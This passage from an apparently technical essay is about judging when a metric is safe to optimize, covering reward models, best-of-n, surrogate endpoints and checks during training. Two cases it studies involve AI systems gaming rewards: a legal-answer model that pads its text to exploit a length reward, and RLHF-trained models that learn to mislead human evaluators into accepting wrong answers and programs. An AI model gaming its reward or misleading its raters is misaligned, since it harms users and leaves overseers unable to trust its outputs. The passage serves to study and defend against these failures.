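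Some errors even help. Suppose the best output scores 1 and has 5% probability, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has 50% probability, and everything else scores −1. The average score is zero, so the mediocre output's logit initially rises eight times as fast as the best one's. The model first concentrates on the mediocre output and can get stuck there for a very long time. If the metric wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks.

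For the same reason, a bad output can do harm even if it doesn't outscore the best one. If it is common and has a middling score, training can stall around it. The robots' training risked stalling around wrong-object failures, because these scored just below successes and were nearly as common at the start.

The researchers found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two formatting rules at once. One reward gave half credit for each rule, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one rule was much easier at first, half credit could lead the model to learn only that rule. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both, but in one such setting it did so in only about half of the runs. In the rest, it learned neither rule because it rarely produced a fully correct response to learn from.

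### Can an accuracy test ignore the benign errors?

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts benign errors as heavily as harmful ones. Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" version that forgives a misranking if the rejected responses all score below the language model's own average. A test example with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y_k^-$ counts as correct if

$$\max_k m(y_k^-) < \max\left\{m(y^+),\,\bar m\right\}$$

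where $\bar m$ is now the average score of the model's responses to that prompt before training. The result depends on the language model, so a reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different models.

The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to represent true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the Spearman correlation with improvement was about 0.29 for harm-aware accuracy and 0.14 for ordinary accuracy. The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest improvement, and the improvement from the one with the highest ordinary accuracy was 26% smaller.

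These predictions are still weak. The correlation stayed below 0.4 for all four language models and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.29 could easily be due to chance. In the Llama experiment, the reward model with the lowest ordinary accuracy and the second-lowest harm-aware accuracy gave the second-largest improvement. The theory suggests giving less weight to improbable responses, but doing so didn't consistently help.

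The correlations also depended on the test examples. Those above come from accuracies on prompts used in training. Accuracies on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well, and the correlations were negative.

Harm-aware accuracy can't detect the problem in the invented example either. The metric in that example scores every success above every plausible failure, so both kinds of accuracy are 100%.

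### Equal correlation, different results

Correlation has a related limitation. Metric A in the table below is the one from the invented example. Metrics B and C also give every success a score of 0.80, but they misjudge different failures. All three have a correlation of 0.72 with success, nearly the same spread of scores and nearly the same average score for failures. The model again starts with 20% successes, and $\beta$ is again 0.25:

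| | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged failures, share before | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Score of misjudged failures | 0.75 | −0.14 | 2.20 |
| Score of other failures | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Successes after optimization | 52% | 59% | 7% |
| Misjudged failures after optimization | 32% | 1% | 90% |

Metric B scores some failures much too low, which does no harm because optimization removes them anyway. Metric C mis-scores only one output in 100 and ranks successes above failures in 99% of pairs, but optimizing it almost eliminates successes.

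A correlation weights each error by how common the output is before optimization. Optimization multiplies that weight by $e^{m/\beta}$, so errors on the highest-scoring outputs can matter far more than all the others. Two metrics can therefore have the same correlation with quality but opposite effects on it when a model is trained on them.

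## What evidence would justify using a metric as a training objective?

Developers often validate a reward by correlating it with human ratings of a sample of outputs. *CogEvol* (2026), a detailed example, describes two language models that write slides and interactive web pages for lessons. The company CogEvol, working with Tsinghua University, trained both models with group relative policy optimization. The reward for web pages combines scores that vision-language models give to screenshots with an automatic test in which a browser operates the page's controls. Pages that fail this test outright get zero.

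The developers compared the reward with human ratings of 128 pages and found a Spearman coefficient of 0.749 and a Pearson coefficient of 0.675. The reward can separate good pages from bad ones over a wide range of quality. Two models, one small and weak and the other large and strong, each wrote eight pages for each of eight prompts. The developers calculated the coefficients across all the pages, but training compares only pages that one model wrote for one prompt.

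Pooling pages from the two models could greatly inflate the correlation. Suppose the strong model's pages are two standard deviations better than the weak model's on both the reward and the human scale. A reward that correlates at only 0.35 with human ratings within each model's pages would have a pooled Pearson coefficient of 0.675. The 128 ratings include 16 groups of eight comparable pages, enough to estimate the within-input correlation to within about 0.16, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper also mentions only "the rater", in the singular, so we can't tell how well a second rater would have agreed.

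An earlier version of the reward used only static views of the page, and training the larger model on it produced games that looked good but didn't work. The model's game score fell by 9.7 points under the screenshot judge, but by 36 under the repaired reward, which included a browser test. After the repair, people tested 30 pages from the new model and found 3 unusable, compared with 6 of 24 before. These human tests are more relevant than the correlation because they cover pages that training produced. But the samples are very small, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

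Better evidence costs more. The kinds described below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, and the later ones justify stronger optimization.

### Labels where the metric scores highest

The minimum evidence is a positive correlation between the metric and human judgments among responses to the same input, measured on outputs from the model that the team plans to train. If the correlation is still positive when scores are converted to percentiles, it justifies using the metric to choose between two outputs. It justifies little more, because a random sample contains few of the outputs that stronger selection would pick.

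With best-of-64, half of the selected outputs lie above the 98.9th percentile of the metric's scores, since $0.5^{1/64} \approx 0.989$. If people label 1,000 random outputs, only about 11 will be in that range. For best-of-1,000, the expected number in the corresponding range is less than one.

A metric can score far more outputs than people can rate, so a team can score outputs first and then choose which ones people rate. For example, it could generate 64 outputs for each of 200 prompts and score all 12,800. People would then rate two outputs per prompt, the highest-scoring one and a random one, without knowing which is which. That takes 400 ratings, and the average difference between the two outputs' ratings is an unbiased estimate of how much best-of-64 improves quality. For best-of-8, the team can draw eight of the same 64 outputs at random and have people rate the highest-scoring one.

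A plot of human ratings against metric scores can show whether quality levels off or falls at the highest metric scores. To estimate an ordinary correlation from these ratings, the team has to give less weight to the kinds of output it oversampled.

### How far ordinary labels can stretch

Biologists who design proteins have the same shortage of labels. They train a model to predict a protein's fitness from its sequence, then use it to propose sequences unlike those it learned from. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to put valid error margins on such predictions. In its experiments, the probability of proposing a sequence $x$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is its predicted fitness. This is the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and a starting model that gives all sequences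 equal probability.

Ordinary conformal prediction looks at a model's errors on labelled examples and makes each interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. This fails for designed proteins, because the model may make larger errors on the sequences it rates highly. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore weight each labelled example by how much more often the design process produces it than the original sampling did:

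$$v(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The resulting intervals provably contain the true value at least 90% of the time, for any prediction model and any number of labels. If the model learned from the same labels, the weights have to be recalculated with each example left out in turn. A simpler version of the method is enough when the model hasn't seen the labels, as in a validation study.

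The method requires that a given sequence's fitness stays the same and that both distributions are known or can be estimated. It also assumes that the design process produces only sequences the original sampling could have produced. Best-of-n fits these conditions well. The weight for an output at percentile $u$ (between 0 and 1) of the metric's scores is $n u^{n-1}$. For a trained language model, the weight is the output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model.

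Random labels, even when weighted, quickly lose their value as optimization increases. Based on the chi-squared divergence, 1,000 random labels are only as informative as about 31 labels of selected outputs for judging best-of-64. With those 1,000 labels, the 90% interval for a top-scoring output becomes infinitely wide once n exceeds about 110, because the output being predicted then carries more than a tenth of the total weight. After reinforcement learning to 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times as probable as before, so a finite interval would take roughly 200,000 random labels. Labelling the optimized outputs directly would take far fewer.

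Even a valid interval can miss the worst outputs, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all predictions. In the earlier example of a rare exploit, best-of-100 selects an exploit 9.5% of the time, so the intervals could miss every exploit and still meet the guarantee.

### Optimizing in stages

A team can get stronger evidence by optimizing the metric at several strengths and having people compare each result with the starting model's outputs, to find where human ratings stop rising. It might try n = 4, 16, 64 and 256 for best-of-n, or save the model at several points in a trial run for reinforcement learning.

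The cost depends on how small an improvement the team wants to detect. If people choose the better of two outputs for each prompt, and the new model's true win rate is $p$, the number of judgments needed is about

$$\frac{\left(1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| True win rate | Judgments needed |
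|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

The figures assume one judgment per prompt and no ties. If half the comparisons are ties and the team discards them, it needs twice as many judgments. Testing four stages for a 55% win rate takes about 3,100 judgments.

Finding the exact peak would take many more, because stages near the peak differ very little. But stopping early loses little of the gain. On the best-of-n curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 91% of it. The team should then test its chosen stage on new prompts, because the best result was probably partly due to luck.

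A successful best-of-n trial justifies using best-of-n up to the largest n tested. It doesn't justify reinforcement learning, which can make an output common even if it was originally too rare to appear among any realistic number of candidates, like the hotel review that BLEURT training produced. A failed trial is evidence against both methods, because if bad outputs score highest in groups of 16, training on the same scores will probably make such outputs more common.

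In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a metric by optimizing it. Their system builds a metric for a new task from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. A language model proposes criteria, the system adds suitable existing metrics, and a regression combines the few that best predict the feedback. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, the resulting metrics had Kendall correlations with human ratings of between 0.15 and 0.38 on five tasks. Correlations like these provide little evidence about whether the metrics are safe to optimize.

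The researchers therefore built a metric for an airline customer-service agent, using 25 tasks with a known measure of success. They used the metric to improve the agent's prompt with GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. On 25 other tasks, the agent's true success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Optimizing true success directly gave 68%, which is not significantly different from 72%.

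This is the right kind of test because it measures true success on new tasks and compares the metric with the real objective under the same optimizer. But the gain was three tasks out of 25, averaged over five trials, and rewriting a prompt changes an agent much less than training its weights can. The result supports using this metric with GEPA for about 2,000 trial runs of the agent, the amount tested.

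### What medicine requires of a substitute

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow, so researchers would like to use a surrogate endpoint, which is something they can measure sooner, such as cholesterol or tumor size. The main lesson of *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) is that a measure's correlation with the outcome is not enough to make it a valid surrogate.

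A well-known case from medicine concerns irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients with these ventricular arrhythmias have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications, and three new drugs suppressed the arrhythmias effectively. US regulators approved the drugs for severe cases, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. In a later randomized trial, 63 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo. Suppressing the arrhythmias with these drugs didn't prevent deaths, even though the arrhythmias predicted them.

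Fleming and DeMets require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predict its effect on the outcome. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) separates two kinds of evidence for this. Individual-level evidence shows that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, while trial-level evidence shows that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Trial-level evidence usually requires many randomized trials, or one large trial that researchers can divide into smaller units such as countries.

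For a metric, the equivalent of a clinical treatment is an optimization run. A correlation across individual outputs is individual-level evidence. Trial-level evidence would come from many runs, each providing one gain in the metric and one gain in human ratings. A system-level correlation looks similar, but it usually compares systems that differ for other reasons, so it can't show what happens when somebody deliberately raises the score. Fernandes and colleagues' translation experiments provide a little trial-level evidence, and it isn't very reassuring, because human ratings didn't always rise with COMET.

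Buyse also describes a "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a significant improvement in the outcome. Translation researchers have a similar threshold for COMET, but it comes from systems that hadn't optimized that metric. A threshold for optimized systems would have to come from optimization runs, and a dozen runs with 780 judgments each would take more than 9,000 in total.

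Even a perfect correlation isn't enough, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a simple graph. The same argument applies to metrics. Suppose a metric equals true quality except that it adds 20 points to any answer with a confident tone. Before training, no answer has this tone, and the average score and average quality are both 50. After training, every answer has it, the average score is 60 and the average quality is 40. The correlation is exactly 1 both times, so a team that only recalculates it on the trained model's outputs would miss the drop in quality. To detect the drop, the team has to directly compare human ratings of the model's answers from before and after training.

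The same paper warns against applying a surrogate to a new class of drugs. Statins lower cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events, but a combined hormone therapy lowered cholesterol and raised the rate of these events. Likewise, a team whose metric has worked well with best-of-n, or with one language model, needs new evidence before using it with reinforcement learning or another model.

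Medicine still uses surrogate endpoints, and Fleming and DeMets recommend them for early trials used to choose which treatments to test in a large trial. A metric can similarly help people choose which of many training runs to put through human evaluation.

### Searching for bad outputs with high scores

A staged trial finds problems that ordinary optimization happens to reach. Before a long training run, a team should also search deliberately for bad outputs with high scores.

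In a milder test, Ryan and colleagues had a language model make outputs worse on purpose, and their metrics scored the damaged version lower in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The metrics therefore detect most ordinary damage, but optimization favors the other cases, in which the damage leaves the score unchanged or raises it.

A stronger test is to train a model against the metric with no other constraint, as de Oliveira and colleagues did with PESQ, and have people examine the highest-scoring outputs. The team can also edit outputs directly to raise their scores. If it finds an exploit, it can repair the metric and search again. If it finds none, a longer search or a different method might still find one, so a longer training run is justified only if people keep checking the outputs.

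The team should name each failure found this way and count it separately in later evaluations, because an average rating can hide it. Typical examples are text in the wrong language, a mistranslated name, a missing answer or a page that doesn't respond. Before training, the team can also check whether outputs with each failure score higher on average than the outputs they compete with.

Rare failures take many trials to rule out. If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This is about 5% when $p = 3/n$, so zero failures in $n$ trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about $3/n$. In CogEvol's human tests, two of 24 pages couldn't be opened before the repair and none of 30 afterward. For 30 trials, the upper bound is about 10%, which is higher than the 8% observed before the repair.

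Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 outputs takes about 3,000 outputs without that failure. Detecting an increase in the failure rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 outputs from each model. A simple program can count some failures, such as responses in the wrong language or without an answer, but counting failures that a person has to read for is much more expensive.

### Checks during training

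The evidence so far comes from before the main training run, which may go further than any trial or take a different path. The team therefore has to repeat its checks during training.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how early such checks can reveal a problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, not on correctness. During training, the reward rose steadily from about −0.5 to 1.7, and accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

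Most of that drop came from missing answers. The model had to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 11%. Responses couldn't exceed 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept increasing beyond that limit. The model filled the space with legal text and usually had no room left for an answer.

The researchers also measured accuracy on 84 other questions early in the run, which lasted 476 steps:

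| Training step | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 33% |

With 84 questions, the drop at step 30 could easily be chance. The drop at step 45 is harder to dismiss as chance, and it came with more than 90% of the run remaining. A program that counted missing answers on a larger sample could have given a clear warning with little extra effort.

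Sahoo and Shenk designed the reward to be superficial, and the model's accuracy was no better than guessing to begin with, so their result isn't an example of a validated metric failing. They used one model and one random seed. They also can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or reached the length limit before it could answer, which a test with a higher limit would settle.

Another score, built to detect this kind of failure, depended almost entirely on length, so it rose along with the reward. A second metric is useful as a check only if it measures something that the reward doesn't.

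Checks meant to catch a collapse can be small. About 85 paired judgments give an 80% chance of detecting that the new model's win rate has fallen to 35%. If the team runs ten such checks at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. That risk is acceptable if an alarm leads only to a pause and a larger evaluation.

### When training misleads the raters

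All of this evidence relies on human judgment, but a model might learn to fool the people who check its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by training models on rewards that imitate human approval. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to test each one.

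After training, people approved of more outputs, but correctness hardly improved. The researchers also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and measured how often people accepted the wrong output:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
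| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reward for programs would have passed an ordinary validation. It was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness. After training, incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were also harder to read.

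The size of these effects is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. For about 87% of the questions, that wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward models hadn't received the story at all, so they could only reward arguments for sounding good.

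Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full stories. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short too. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect normally is.

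The criticism weakens the story results more than the programming ones, and the general objection remains. A check can't detect mistakes that its raters share with the raters whose judgments shaped the reward. A team should therefore give its evaluators more time and better information than the original raters had, including the source text and tools for testing claims. For part of the sample, it should use tasks with known answers or have several experts work without a time limit.

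The team can also use those tasks to check the raters. It can mix outputs it knows to be wrong into the evaluation, some from the model before training and some from after, and count how often raters accept them. With about 115 wrong outputs from each version of the model, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 48%, about the size of the change that Wen, Zhong and colleagues found for programs.
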